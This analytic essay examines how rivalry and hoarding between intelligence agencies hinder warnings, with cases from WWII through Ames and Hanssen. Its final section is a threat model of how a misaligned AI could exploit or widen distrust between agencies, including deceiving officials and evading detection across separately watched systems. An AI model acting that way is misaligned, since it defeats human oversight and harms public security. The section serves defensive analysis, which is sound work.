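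Companies publish earnings every quarter, so forecasters soon learn whether they were right, but intelligence analysts often face questions that arise only once. A president also can't average "the missiles are for defense" with "the missiles are for attack." Still, the experiment suggests that a president who hears from only one analyst benefits if that analyst has consulted the others, while a president who compares several analysts benefits if each has reached a conclusion alone.

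### Sharing the evidence and comparing the judgments later

These results support having agencies pool their reports, then having analysts write their conclusions separately before comparing and revising them. Reason proposed something close to this, with analysts sharing raw data but not seeing their peers' earlier conclusions. Hung and Plott also found that groups did better when members earned money for a correct majority instead of a correct personal guess, because this gave them a reason to reveal what they had seen.

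Pooling raw evidence can mislead everyone if the reports don't describe their sources properly. Before the 2003 Iraq war, several American agencies relied on an Iraqi informant known as Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile germ-weapon laboratories. The Americans had little direct access to him, and doubts about his reliability did not reach everyone who used his reports. To judge a report, analysts need to know how its source got the information and whether other reports come from the same person.

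Secrecy makes that difficult because an agency can often share a judgment without identifying its source, but a raw report may reveal who talked. The need to protect sources therefore encourages agencies to share their conclusions, which are most likely to cause herding, and withhold the details that would let others check them.

Independent judgments also help only if their readers take them seriously. Iraq had tried to buy aluminum tubes that the CIA thought were for enriching uranium. Experts at the Energy Department, who knew far more about enrichment, thought the tubes were probably for something else, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. Investigators concluded after the war that the tubes were for rockets. The October 2002 intelligence estimate recorded the dissent, but most agencies supported the CIA's view, and counting agencies gave the experts no more weight than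 agencies that knew less about the subject.

### When competition only rewards hoarding

Competition is most useful when agencies compete to interpret the same evidence. An agency then gains by finding a mistake or offering a better explanation. If agencies can also win by having a report that nobody else has read, competition for influence rewards them for withholding it, and the president can't tell whether the winner had better analysts or just exclusive information. One way to find out would be to give the losing agency the same report and see whether it reached the same conclusion.

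Rivalry in collecting intelligence is harder to judge. Two agencies with separate spies can check each other's reports, as long as both share them. If they don't, the government has paid for two sources but cannot compare them.

Landau's calculation also assumes that each agency could recognize the threat alone. Suppose instead that three agencies each hold one piece of information about a plot, and that recognizing the plot requires all three pieces. If each agency passes on its piece 80 percent of the time, all three arrive only about 51 percent of the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and the government misses the plot the other 49 percent. These agencies are as reliable as those in his calculation, but the government now needs all three to succeed instead of just one.

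Some information doesn't need competing interpretations. Two agencies studying why al Qaeda sent men to Malaysia might each notice something the other missed. But al-Mihdhar's passport number was a plain fact, and sending it to the State Department would not have made anyone's analysis less independent.

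## Whether a shared crisis suspends rivalry

In an emergency, rival agencies might put their quarrels aside because the danger to the country matters more than who gets the credit. Or they might compete harder, because an emergency can determine which of them gets money, powers or blame afterward. Some research supports each expectation.

### Unity against an outsider

In a 1908 essay on conflict, Georg Simmel argued that a fight with outsiders pushes a group's members so close together that they must either get along or break apart. The American sociologist Lewis Coser developed the idea in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956). He held that an outside threat unites a group only if its members already think the group is worth preserving and see the threat as aimed at all of them. Otherwise, it may split them.

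Intelligence officers presumably want their country to survive, but some, like the NSA official who glued his old badge back together, have little attachment to the wider intelligence community. They may also disagree about which agency a threat concerns. In the account Sales follows, when an FBI officer at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center asked to tell the bureau about al-Mihdhar's travel, CIA officers replied that this was "not a matter for the FBI."

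In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif tested a related idea on 22 boys at a summer camp in Oklahoma. *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* describes how two groups formed separately and then competed until they avoided each other even during pleasant activities. The hostility eased after the boys faced a series of problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a failed water supply and a stalled truck.

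The boys could see that they needed each other, but a CIA officer with a useful report may not know that the FBI needs it. The boys also had no budgets or careers at stake.

Stein (1976), in *Conflict and Cohesion*, reviewed studies from sociology, anthropology, psychology and political science and found that outside conflict unites groups only under some conditions. *The Conflict–Cohesion Hypothesis* (2011) lists stronger bonds, self-sacrifice and stereotyping of outsiders among the effects of conflict. For an FBI agent under pressure, those outsiders may include the CIA. One analyst told Bridget Nolan that the CIA and the FBI had grown closer through "mutual hatred" of the National Counterterrorism Center. This is the effect Simmel expected, although the common enemy was another American agency.

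### Why a crisis might reduce sharing

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed that individuals, groups and organizations under threat take in less information, concentrate control among fewer people, and then fall back on familiar responses, a tendency known as threat rigidity. Amabile and Conti (1999) applied the theory to a company that was cutting staff, and defined a threat as an outside event that people expect to harm their vital interests.

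A familiar response may work well against a familiar danger, but *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) warns that it can do harm in a new or very large crisis. One remedy it suggests is crew resource management, which trains airline crews to question a captain's mistakes.

An agency under threat may thus withhold a report without considering its rivals. If senior managers insist on approving every release, the resulting queue should delay reports within the agency as well as those going outside it, whereas rivalry should mainly affect what competitors receive. But the theory that threats make organizations rigid needs more testing. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers had often strayed from the theory's assumptions and still needed to establish which threats produce rigidity.

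A crisis also changes the earlier sum, in which sharing a report brought an agency 5 but cost it 2 in risk to the source and 10 in lost credit. Suppose a crisis multiplies the report's value to the country by g and the value of the credit by k. The agency now shares when

5g > 2 + 10k

If the credit is worth no more than before (k = 1), g has to exceed 2.4. If it is worth four times as much (k = 4), g has to exceed 8.4. A crisis can therefore increase or reduce sharing, depending on whether g or k grows faster.

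A warning is worth little once the danger has passed, but agencies may keep competing for credit for as long as officials hold inquiries and rewrite budgets. *The politics of crisis exploitation* observes that the fortunes of officials and institutions may be settled within days or remain uncertain for years, as NASA's did after the loss of *Challenger*.

### Disasters and hostage crises

The most direct study of rivalry in crises is a 1991 paper by the political scientists Uriel Rosenthal, Paul 't Hart and Alexander Kouzmin, reprinted in Boin's *Crisis Management* (2008). It mostly concerns disasters, riots and hostage-takings. The three argue that a leader's attention doesn't stop people from quarreling over operations, and that those quarrels can spread upward. They dispute an earlier view that bureaucratic politics thrives mainly on issues of moderate importance because presidents and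 prime ministers take charge of the most serious ones.

One case is the disaster at the Heysel stadium in Brussels on May 29, 1985, when supporters of the English soccer club Liverpool attacked fans of the Italian club Juventus and 39 people died. The city police and the national Gendarmerie had disagreed about who should lead security, so they had divided the stadium diagonally and taken half each. As the danger grew, the city police tried nine times to warn the Gendarmerie, which was responsible for the section where people were being crushed, but only three warnings reached its commander. The Gendarmerie also refused to share information with the rescue services. It later used its poor performance to argue successfully for a larger budget.

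Agencies can also clash when they all want to help. After an earthquake in San Salvador in October 1986, rescue teams from 14 countries concentrated on one building where nearly 300 people had been trapped. They argued so fiercely over methods that work stopped on the fourth day and the interior minister had to intervene.

Rosenthal and colleagues identify four causes of conflict between agencies during a crisis. Agencies know that their standing is at stake, and they expect money and staff to be redistributed afterward. They may also have little experience of working together, and each may sincerely believe that its own approach is best. The last two causes can produce quarrels even among people who want nothing for themselves.

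Rivalry was useful in the Netherlands in 1977, when South Moluccan militants seeking independence from Indonesia seized a train and an elementary school. Local officials thought the ministers in The Hague were too far away to understand the situation, while officials in the ministers' crisis center worried that local officials were too involved. But officials with different views had to work in the same command centers, and the ministers' center made the major decisions. Their disagreements led them to share information and question one another's plans, and they had more than two weeks to do so. The same layers of command had been poorly suited to quick decisions early in a similar crisis in 1975.

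Too much unity can also lead officials to withhold information. Before the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980, CIA director Stansfield Turner had secret estimates that the mission was very unlikely to succeed. He did not mention them at the final planning meetings because he did not want to weaken the group's readiness to act. The mission also suffered from rivalry, because all four armed services wanted a part in it, and Marine pilots ended up flying Navy helicopters they did not know well.

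These cases suggest that emergencies don't automatically end rivalry, but they can't show how often it survives, because the paper does not count the emergencies in which agencies got along. Police and rescue services also have fewer sources to protect than intelligence agencies, so they have fewer good reasons to withhold information.

### Wartime rivals

Secret agencies also competed during the Second World War, when the threat was much greater. In 1940 the US Army and Navy were both working on Japan's diplomatic codes, and neither wanted to give up the work, so they agreed that the Army would handle messages sent on even dates and the Navy those sent on odd dates. This avoided duplication and gave both services a fair share of the credit, although the date of a message has nothing to do with which service can best decode it.

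In 1941 the US Army and Navy split the decoding of Japanese diplomatic messages by date, with the Army taking even dates and the Navy odd ones. They exchanged their results, so neither was hoarding, and they ignored the split when they had to. On Saturday, December 6, Navy codebreakers began decoding a long message from Tokyo because the Army's office was closing for the weekend, and Army staff later helped. The message did not mention Pearl Harbor. A greater weakness than the split was that no office was responsible for combining all the available intelligence about Japan. In mid-1942 the Navy left diplomatic messages to the Army because it needed its codebreakers for Japan's naval codes. The war had led the Navy to give up some of its codebreaking, but not the part closest to its main work.

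Other boundaries caused trouble. According to *In World War II*, the FBI was responsible for intelligence in most of the Western Hemisphere, while the Army covered Europe, Africa and the Panama Canal Zone. *Wedge*, a popular history of the rivalry between the FBI and the CIA, describes a double agent whom the Navy was running in Hawaii. If he moved to the mainland, the Navy and the FBI would both have a claim to him. But the FBI also worked for other departments. According to a CIA journal article, the foreign intelligence service that the FBI set up in 1940 collected political and economic information at the State Department's request.

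When the FBI interrupted the OSS burglary at the Spanish embassy in October 1942, the United States had been at war for ten months. The two agencies had the same enemies, but the FBI considered spying inside the country its turf. J. Edgar Hoover may also not have known about the coming Allied landings in North Africa, which made the burglary urgent. Much of the story comes from a memoir by Donald Downes, the OSS officer in charge of the burglary, so it may be unfair to the FBI.

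HistoryNet describes another quarrel, from the following spring. An OSS source in Lisbon took papers from a wastebasket at the Japanese embassy, and the OSS passed them to the Army's codebreakers. The Army feared that Japan would discover the theft and change codes the Americans were already reading. Its intelligence chief, George Strong, used the affair against William Donovan, the head of the OSS, who had to restrict his service's operations in Spain. The theft did endanger the codebreaking, but the Army had largely shut the OSS out of the decoded messages, so OSS officers had little way of knowing what they were risking.

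British agencies also quarreled while their country was in danger of invasion. The Secret Intelligence Service, or MI6, wanted its agents in occupied Europe to avoid attention, but sabotage by the Special Operations Executive provoked German searches in the same places. MI6 also restricted MI5's access to decoded messages from the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service. Yet from January 1941, MI5, MI6 and the armed services met weekly in a committee that decided what true information Britain's double agents could send to Germany. Its members had to cooperate because one careless message could have exposed the whole deception.

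In Germany, the Abwehr and the SS intelligence service competed for most of the war, even as defeat approached. Hitler ended the contest in February 1944 by putting most of the Abwehr under SS control.

### Cooperation after 2001 and before the invasion of Ukraine

The FBI's joint terrorism task forces bring federal agents and local police together under an FBI supervisor. The first opened in New York in 1980. There were 35 before September 11, 2001, and more than 100 a decade later. Local officers receive clearances, and the FBI can pay for their overtime, so police departments gain something by taking part.

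The growth in task forces does not show how much their members tell one another. After the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, the city's police commissioner testified that nobody had told his department about the FBI's 2011 inquiry into one of the bombers, although Boston officers served on the task force. The FBI replied that those officers had access to a database containing the information. As with the Christmas bombing plot of 2009, people had access to the relevant record but did not notice it.

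Sharing went further before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In the fall of 2021, US intelligence agencies concluded that Russia was preparing a large attack. President Joe Biden sent CIA director William Burns to warn Moscow, and Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed NATO allies. The administration also published selected findings, including an alleged Russian plan to film a staged attack as a pretext for war. It accepted some risk to sources in order to warn the world.

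Many French and German officials still doubted that Russia would carry out a full invasion, partly because they remembered the false claims about Iraq's weapons. Sharing intelligence had not produced a common view of the threat, one of Coser's conditions for unity. American officials were right about the invasion but wrongly expected Kyiv to fall quickly, and wide sharing did not correct that mistake.

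The episode is better evidence that a determined White House can get secrets released than that American agencies stopped competing. A president can also cut off sharing, as the Trump administration did in March 2025 when it suspended intelligence support to Ukraine for about a week during a dispute over peace talks.

### What differed between the cases

| Case | Who could settle disputes | Time available | Result |
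|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese codes, 1940–1941 | Nobody below the president | More than a year | The services divided the work, but nobody combined all the intelligence |
| Spanish embassy, 1942 | Nobody below the president | Less than three weeks before the landings | The FBI stopped the burglary |
| British double agents, from 1941 | A joint committee | Years | Steady cooperation despite quarrels |
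| Heysel stadium, 1985 | Nobody in charge of both forces | Minutes | Most of the warnings failed |
| Dutch hostage crisis, 1977 | Ministers | More than two weeks | Useful disagreement |
| Joint terrorism task forces, after 2001 | An FBI supervisor | No fixed limit | Regular cooperation with gaps |
| Warning about Ukraine, 2021–2022 | The White House | Months | Wide sharing, though some allies had doubts |

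Agencies generally did better when they had time to argue and somebody had the authority to settle their disputes. Sharing the credit may also have helped, as it apparently did with the Japanese codes, but it did not give anyone the job of combining the intelligence. Neither a common enemy nor a deadline was enough to make agencies cooperate. The FBI and the OSS remained rivals while fighting the same enemy, and the police at Heysel failed to coordinate even though they had only minutes to act.

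Seven selected cases can't establish that a leader's authority causes agencies to cooperate. Leaders may find it easier to take charge when their agencies already agree, so authority could be partly a result of cooperation. Agencies can also cooperate without an order from above. According to Sales, the NSA withheld intercepts of al Qaeda's satellite phone calls from the FBI until the FBI planned its own antennas to intercept them. That plan left the NSA with less to gain by refusing, even though the enemy was the same.

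### How long cooperation lasts

Public records probably exaggerate how often crises produce rivalry, because governments investigate failures more than successes. Suppose serious rivalry affects 20 of 100 crises, and that half of those crises end badly, compared with a quarter of the other 80. An investigator who studies only the 30 bad outcomes will find rivalry in a third of them, although it affected only a fifth of all crises. The Ukraine case may have the opposite bias, since officials whose warning proved right had good reason to tell journalists how well they had worked together.

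A crisis seems to change officers' fear of withholding a warning more than their other motives. That fear grew in the summer of 2001 and again after the September 11 attacks, and it made some officers more willing to share. The desire to protect sources, turf and future budgets has been more constant, appearing in disputes during the Second World War as well as in those over al Qaeda.

Within about five years of September 11, these older concerns were visible again, and in some places they had never gone away. In late 2006, a working group of ODNI and six departments recommended letting an agency accept a foreign government's limits on sharing its intelligence with other American agencies. Sales interprets this as a pact in which each agency agreed not to demand the others' foreign reports. The agencies also had a legitimate reason to accept such limits, because some governments would otherwise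 have refused to share.

Cooperation may last longer if leaders give people a permanent place to work together while the crisis is still recent. The joint task forces have their own offices and supervisors, and they continued after the alarm over the 2001 attacks had faded.

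## How hostile services have used distrust between agencies

An enemy can benefit from distrust between agencies whether or not it caused the distrust. Soviet and Russian intelligence services benefited greatly from divisions among their opponents in the twentieth century. They planned some of these gains, but the CIA and the FBI did much of the damage themselves.

### A false source with many customers

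In the early 1920s the Soviet security police created a fake underground movement of Russian monarchists, known as the Trust. Its representatives told Russian exiles that the movement was preparing to overthrow the Bolsheviks. The exiles vouched for it to foreign intelligence services, which had few sources of their own inside the Soviet Union.

Polish, Estonian and Finnish officers all dealt with the Trust, and some of them carried its mail in diplomatic bags. In return they received military reports that Soviet officials had prepared. Each service had reason to hide this valuable connection from the others. If two services did compare their reports, the reports might agree only because the same people had written both.

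The Trust also lured opponents into Soviet territory. In September 1925 Sidney Reilly, a former British agent, crossed the Finnish border to meet its supposed leaders, and the Soviet authorities executed him that November. Polish officers later asked the Trust for the Soviet mobilization plan and concluded that the one they received was false. In April 1927 Eduard Opperput, one of the main participants, fled to Finland and exposed the deception.

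Moscow planned this operation, but rivalry between its victims was only part of the reason it worked. The exiles badly wanted to believe in the movement, and they might have done so even if every service had shared its reports. Much of the story comes from exiles and Soviet officials, who both had reason to embellish it.

### The CIA's search for a mole

James Angleton, who headed the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974, saw the Trust as a precedent for what Moscow might be doing to the CIA. He was also suspicious because his friend Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer, had turned out to be a Soviet spy.

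In December 1961 Anatoliy Golitsyn, an officer of the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, defected to the United States. According to CF2R's *In His Defector He Trusted*, he said that a mole, or spy inside an intelligence service, whom he knew only as "Sasha," had worked in the CIA's European branch before moving to Washington. The CIA's Soviet division normally handled defectors, but Angleton's staff took charge of Golitsyn. Golitsyn warned that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him. He may have been sincere, but the warning also protected him, because any later defector who contradicted him would look like a fraud.

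Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, approached the CIA in 1962 and defected in February 1964. He said he had seen the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, who had killed President Kennedy the previous November, and that the KGB had never recruited Oswald. But Nosenko had lied about his rank, and parts of his story were inconsistent. Angleton and the leaders of the Soviet division concluded that Moscow had sent him.

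The CIA locked Nosenko up in April 1964 without a trial. John Hart, a retired CIA officer who reviewed the case, told Congress in 1978 that the agency had held him for 1,277 days and questioned him on only 292 of them. For much of that time, it kept him in a concrete cell built for him.

The officers who doubted Nosenko did not always check their evidence. A March 1964 memo claimed that he had supplied almost no useful intelligence about Soviet affairs. A later memo, published by The Black Vault, says this was wrong and that nobody had consulted the three officers best qualified to judge.

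The suspicion damaged the CIA's other work against the Soviet Union. Officers who assume that Moscow controls every new source have little reason to recruit any. A declassified CIA study of the affair quotes a 1966 letter in which Leonard McCoy, an officer in the Soviet division, warned of its "morbid effect" on intelligence collection. The agency's inspector general also strongly criticized the division's performance between 1964 and 1967.

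Several CIA officers lost their jobs or promotions. Peter Karlow, whose surname began with K, the letter Golitsyn associated with Sasha, had to leave in 1963. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1994) found that the CIA had fired some officers without adequate justification and later compensated several. Angleton himself eventually came under suspicion. The Stacks Reader's *The Shadow of the Mole* lists him among the senior officials named as possible Soviet agents, but nobody proved any of those allegations.

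The FBI believed Nosenko, partly because his information helped it identify spies. Two Soviet officials in New York who secretly worked for the FBI supported him, but Angleton suspected them too. One of them, Dmitri Polyakov, kept supplying valuable secrets for years. The Soviet Union executed him in 1988, which is strong evidence that it had not planted him.

The dispute over defectors was only one reason for bad relations between the agencies. In 1970 J. Edgar Hoover cut off most of the FBI's formal contact with the CIA after the CIA refused to identify an FBI employee who had leaked information to it. The CIA's study covers little of the quarrel over Nosenko because its investigators lacked the time, staff and authority to examine the FBI's "rather extensive involvement".

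### Whether Moscow planned the mole hunt

There is no good evidence that the KGB sent Golitsyn or Nosenko to set American agencies against each other, although it sent false information to the West and had placed spies in Western intelligence services. Both men appear as genuine defectors in notes that Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, brought to Britain in 1992.

Nosenko's main accuser was Tennent Bagley, who had handled his case. According to The Washington Times (2007), Bagley listed the anomalies in an 885-page report, and he still thought Nosenko was a false defector more than forty years after the defection. The newspaper's reviewer says one of the best rebuttals is *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment*, a 1987 article by Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA officer.

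Heuer describes five ways to judge a defector. An investigator can look for a motive for deception, count contradictions, compare the defector with a trusted source, weigh what the other side has lost, or test predictions that follow from each theory. He observes that the two sides in the Nosenko dispute used different tests and largely ignored each other's arguments. Those who believed in a Soviet plot thought that the more valuable the information was, the larger the deception must be, while Nosenko's supporters thought the KGB would never have given away so many of its own agents.

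Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a defector is false. If he expects 80 percent of real defectors and 20 percent of false ones to reveal a valuable agent, his estimate falls to 20 percent when the defector reveals one. But if he expects both kinds to reveal valuable agents equally often, his estimate stays at 50 percent however many agents the defector reveals.

Heuer's argument about cost is more persuasive than Bagley's list of anomalies. The anomalies show that Nosenko lied or misremembered, but a genuine defector may exaggerate his importance to win better treatment. Defending Nosenko was also risky. Heuer feared that his position on the case would block his advancement in operations, according to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*.

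The best explanation is that Moscow's real deceptions made Angleton's theory plausible, but the CIA itself was responsible for what followed. The public record is incomplete. Cleveland Cram, a retired CIA officer, spent six years writing a twelve-volume history of Angleton's staff. The Intercept's *The Complex Legacy of CIA Counterintelligence Chief James Angleton* (2018) reported that the history had never been made public.

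### False leads that protected Aldrich Ames

CIA officers reacted against Angleton's methods by becoming too reluctant to suspect one another, which benefited Aldrich Ames. Ames was responsible for checking the CIA's Soviet operations for signs of betrayal when he began selling secrets to the KGB in April 1985.

On June 13, 1985, Ames gave the KGB documents identifying more than ten CIA and FBI sources, partly because those sources might have learned of his spying and reported it. The KGB then arrested so many of them that the CIA could see something was wrong. Ames later said his handlers regretted that the arrests had endangered him but believed their political leaders had felt they had little choice.

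The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes how the KGB tried to hide how it had identified the CIA's agents. From October 1985 it told its own ranks that Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA officer who had also betrayed secrets, was mainly to blame. It made some arrested agents appear to be safe and let CIA officers hear that others had been caught through carelessness. It also gave false explanations to agents it knew were working for the CIA, then arrested them too.

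These efforts wasted a lot of time, but so did leads that Moscow apparently had nothing to do with.

| When | What investigators examined | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| From October 1985 | Signs that lost agents were safe or had been careless | The KGB |
| Early to August 1987 | Whether a Marine guard had let the KGB into the US embassy in Moscow | Another guard, who later withdrew the claim |
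| 1988–1989 | A CIA employee's unexplained spending | A colleague's tip; the money was inherited |
| 1988–1990 | Claims that poor technique had exposed five agents | The KGB |
| From August 1990, for more than a year | A supposed mole recruited in the 1970s | A defector whose lead proved unreliable |
| October 1991 | A supposed Soviet-born mole in the CIA | A CIA officer who had probably invented the story |

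By late 1986 some CIA staff suspected that the KGB was deliberately misleading them. They told the FBI about the false leads, but recognizing these as tricks did not bring either agency closer to concluding that the KGB was protecting a mole.

The CIA was slow to give the FBI a larger role. After a joint meeting in December 1986, a CIA participant worried about the FBI's curiosity and wrote that the agency had to decide how far to "open ourselves up to" the bureau. The CIA gave the FBI summaries of lost cases but not open access to its operational files. CIA investigators also hesitated to seek financial expertise from outside their directorate because they thought outsiders would not understand its culture.

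In 1991 two FBI agents joined two CIA officers in a full-time unit. In 1992 the unit found that many deposits in Ames's bank accounts matched his meetings with a Soviet diplomat, and FBI field office records showed that he had never reported many of those meetings. Even then, the unit did not formally notify FBI headquarters. The FBI set up its own investigative team in March 1993 and arrested Ames on February 21, 1994.

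The CIA's inspector general called coordination between the CIA and the FBI "exemplary," while the Senate committee called the sharing of counterintelligence information "a serious problem." The joint meetings were unusually cooperative by past standards, but the CIA still kept the FBI at a distance from important parts of the search.

Earlier FBI involvement might have shortened the search, but distrust of the FBI explains only part of the delay. In November 1989 a colleague told the CIA that Ames seemed to be living beyond his means. An investigator learned that Ames had bought a $540,000 house with no recorded mortgage. The investigator then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over the work. The CIA had enough evidence to investigate Ames further without asking anyone else.

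### Robert Hanssen and the wrong suspect

Robert Hanssen was an FBI agent who spied for Moscow from 1979 to 2001, with long breaks. He betrayed some of the same sources as Ames, and the FBI kept looking for another mole after Ames's arrest. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) concluded that the FBI was pursuing "the wrong suspect at the wrong agency."

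The suspect, whom the inspector general does not name, was Brian Kelley, a CIA counterintelligence officer. FBI agents secretly searched his home and sent a man posing as a Russian contact to offer to help him escape. Kelley reported the visit to the FBI, but the CIA still put him on leave, and the FBI interviewed members of his family.

The inspector general thought the FBI's initial choice of suspect was understandable given what it knew. But the investigators became convinced he was guilty, partly because some of his behavior was ambiguous and partly because they believed they had chosen him by an objective method. Several senior FBI managers had doubts, but the FBI still sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that presented him as a major spy and omitted important weaknesses in the case.

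The FBI had no comparable investigation of its own people. It had information suggesting that the mole might be an FBI employee, but it did not open even a preliminary inquiry into one until late 2000. After the FBI lost two of its Soviet sources in the 1980s, its document controls were so poor that its analysts could not determine which employees had known about the sources. The analysts then reported finding no evidence of a spy in the FBI.

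The CIA might have challenged this reasoning, but it was not an equal partner in the search. The FBI also failed to keep it informed about cases that did not involve CIA employees, such as that of Earl Pitts, another FBI agent who spied for Moscow. CIA officers therefore knew less than they should have about the possibility that the mole worked for the FBI.

There is no evidence that Moscow framed Kelley. Hanssen had hidden his name from his Russian handlers, so they could not easily have directed suspicion away from him. In late 2000 the FBI obtained material from a Russian source, including a recording of the mole's voice. Agents expected to hear Kelley but recognized Hanssen, whom they arrested on February 18, 2001.

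### Why suspicion is hard to remove

Moscow needed good information to plan its deceptions. The Trust's organizers knew what the exiles hoped to hear, and in 1985 Ames told the KGB which Soviet citizens were working for the CIA and what a recent KGB defector was telling his American interviewers. Moscow did not need such information to benefit from the hunt for Sasha or the investigation of Kelley, because the CIA and the FBI were already misleading themselves.

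It takes much less effort to raise a suspicion than to disprove it. In June 1988 a KGB officer gave the CIA false explanations for the loss of five agents, and CIA officers spent much of the next two years analyzing those explanations. By August 1991 the joint unit had listed 198 CIA employees with access to the lost cases and chosen 29 of them, including Ames, for priority attention. As far as anyone knows, the other 28 had done nothing to cause the losses, but investigators could not rule them out without learning a great deal about each.

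It is also hard to prove that someone is not a spy. If a search finds nothing, the suspect may be innocent or just careful. The FBI cleared Kelley only after it found Hanssen, and the CIA's decision to clear Nosenko did not persuade Bagley.

Sharing information can help a spy. From 1990 to 1991 Ames worked in the CIA's Counterintelligence Center, which was responsible for the search that eventually identified him. In 1999 Hanssen found the investigation of Kelley in the FBI's computer system and decided to warn Moscow about it. Restrictions on access might have kept that information from him.

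Withholding information can also help a spy. In January 1986 the CIA greatly reduced the number of people who knew about its new Soviet agents. This may have protected the agents, but their survival later led some officers to conclude that the cause of the earlier losses was no longer a problem, although Ames was still passing secrets to the KGB.

After Hanssen's arrest, the Justice Department's inspector general recommended that senior officials from the CIA and other agencies take turns in an operational post in the FBI's counterespionage section. An outsider in that job could ask why the FBI was investigating only CIA employees, but would also be one more person who could betray the investigation.

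## Which incentives an AI system could exploit

Distrust between agencies could also benefit a rogue artificial intelligence (AI) system, an enemy with no spies or government behind it. Researchers call such a system misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. In 2026 technology executives warned that AI could go rogue, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

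Agencies would have most of the same incentives to withhold information when dealing with a misaligned AI as when dealing with a foreign spy. An agency that shared what it knew could still lose a source or lose credit to a rival. But the first evidence would probably be in a company's records, which agencies can rarely read without the company's help.

The AI system under suspicion might also be a product that some agencies use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to remove the AI company Anthropic from all military work after a dispute over how the Pentagon could use its products, but the NSA kept working with the company, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. An agency that relies on a model has a reason to play down warnings about it, while one that has dropped the model has a reason to believe them. Nobody has publicly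 accused the Pentagon or the NSA of doing this.

### Benefiting from divisions and widening them

An AI system could benefit from agencies hoarding information without causing it or even knowing that the agencies exist. It would only need enough access and skill to do harm in places that different organizations watch. Each organization might then see one odd event and think little of it.

Suppose an odd log entry is five times as likely if a dangerous AI is at work as if it isn't, and that the initial chance of a dangerous AI is 1 in 1,000. An agency with one such entry should raise its estimate to about 0.5 percent. If four agencies pooled four independent entries, they should raise it to about 38 percent. (The entries would be worth less if they had a shared innocent cause, such as a faulty software update.)

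Familiar incentives could keep those four entries apart. An agency protecting its turf might finish its own inquiry before telling anyone, and an officer who isn't sure what an entry means might not share it for fear of looking foolish. Agencies could also neglect the new work of collecting reports about AI, as the CIA neglected watchlisting.

An AI that acted to widen the divisions would need much more, including a way to get material to officials and the ability to deceive trained people who can check with one another. It could easily learn about quarrels between agencies from published histories, but finding out what an agency currently believes, and which secret sources could expose a lie, would be much harder. In 1985 the KGB learned such things from Aldrich Ames. An AI tool on a classified network might be able to read this information itself, so the risk depends heavily on how much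 access agencies give their own tools.

| | Benefiting from existing divisions | Acting to widen them |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Systems that different organizations watch | A channel to officials, or a place among their tools |
| Knowledge of the agencies | None | Who distrusts whom, and what each can check |
| Ability | Enough to do harm before anyone compares notes | Deception that survives expert scrutiny for a long time |
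| Incentives involved | Turf, fear of blame, neglect of unfamiliar work | Desire for exclusive reports, suspicion of rivals, source protection |

No public report up to early December 2026 describes an AI system setting security agencies against each other, though a case could be secret or unrecognized. An AI could benefit from existing divisions with little access or skill, so that is the more immediate danger.

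### Who handles AI threats in the United States

Responsibility for AI threats is spread across several departments. The main document is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The table also draws on Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* and the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

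| Body | Work on AI threats in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI center of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (Commerce) | Tests companies' models, by agreement, for cyber, biological and chemical dangers |
| NSA (Defense) | Its director decides which models' hacking abilities make them "covered frontier models" |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (Homeland Security) | Directs the defense of civilian federal networks; helps design the testing of models |
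| Treasury | Organizes a clearinghouse for software flaws; helps design the testing |
| Justice, including the FBI | Investigates and prosecutes crimes involving AI |
| CIA | The order names no role for it; its usual work abroad would cover foreign AI programs |
| Super Intelligence Force (White House) | Coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and others |

In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Its other members run the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office, and the Pentagon's research and engineering. The force answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff and is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence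 chief steering AI* that the force was concentrating on using existing law to make companies behave responsibly.

The June order is about models' ability to break into computers and does not make anyone responsible for finding out whether a model pursues unintended aims. An agency could therefore treat a misaligned AI as another agency's problem, especially if it had not yet broken a law or damaged a network.

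Testing models has already caused a turf dispute. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, told the standards institute's center to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. According to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story, some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had given a new group work that the center was already doing.

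The center kept testing models and working with other agencies, so this was not necessarily hoarding. But the public and outside researchers clearly lost information, because the order also classifies the new testing process. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, warns that even some of a model's developers may not learn the results if they lack clearances. Within the government, access to the results will also depend on who is judged to need them.

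The center has little power to resist. It has $10 million a year and no permanent head, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings, while others think the arrangement could bring the center more attention and money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that the center's tests had little influence on the government's decisions about several new models. The center's British counterpart has far more money and staff and works closely with Britain's cybersecurity agency.

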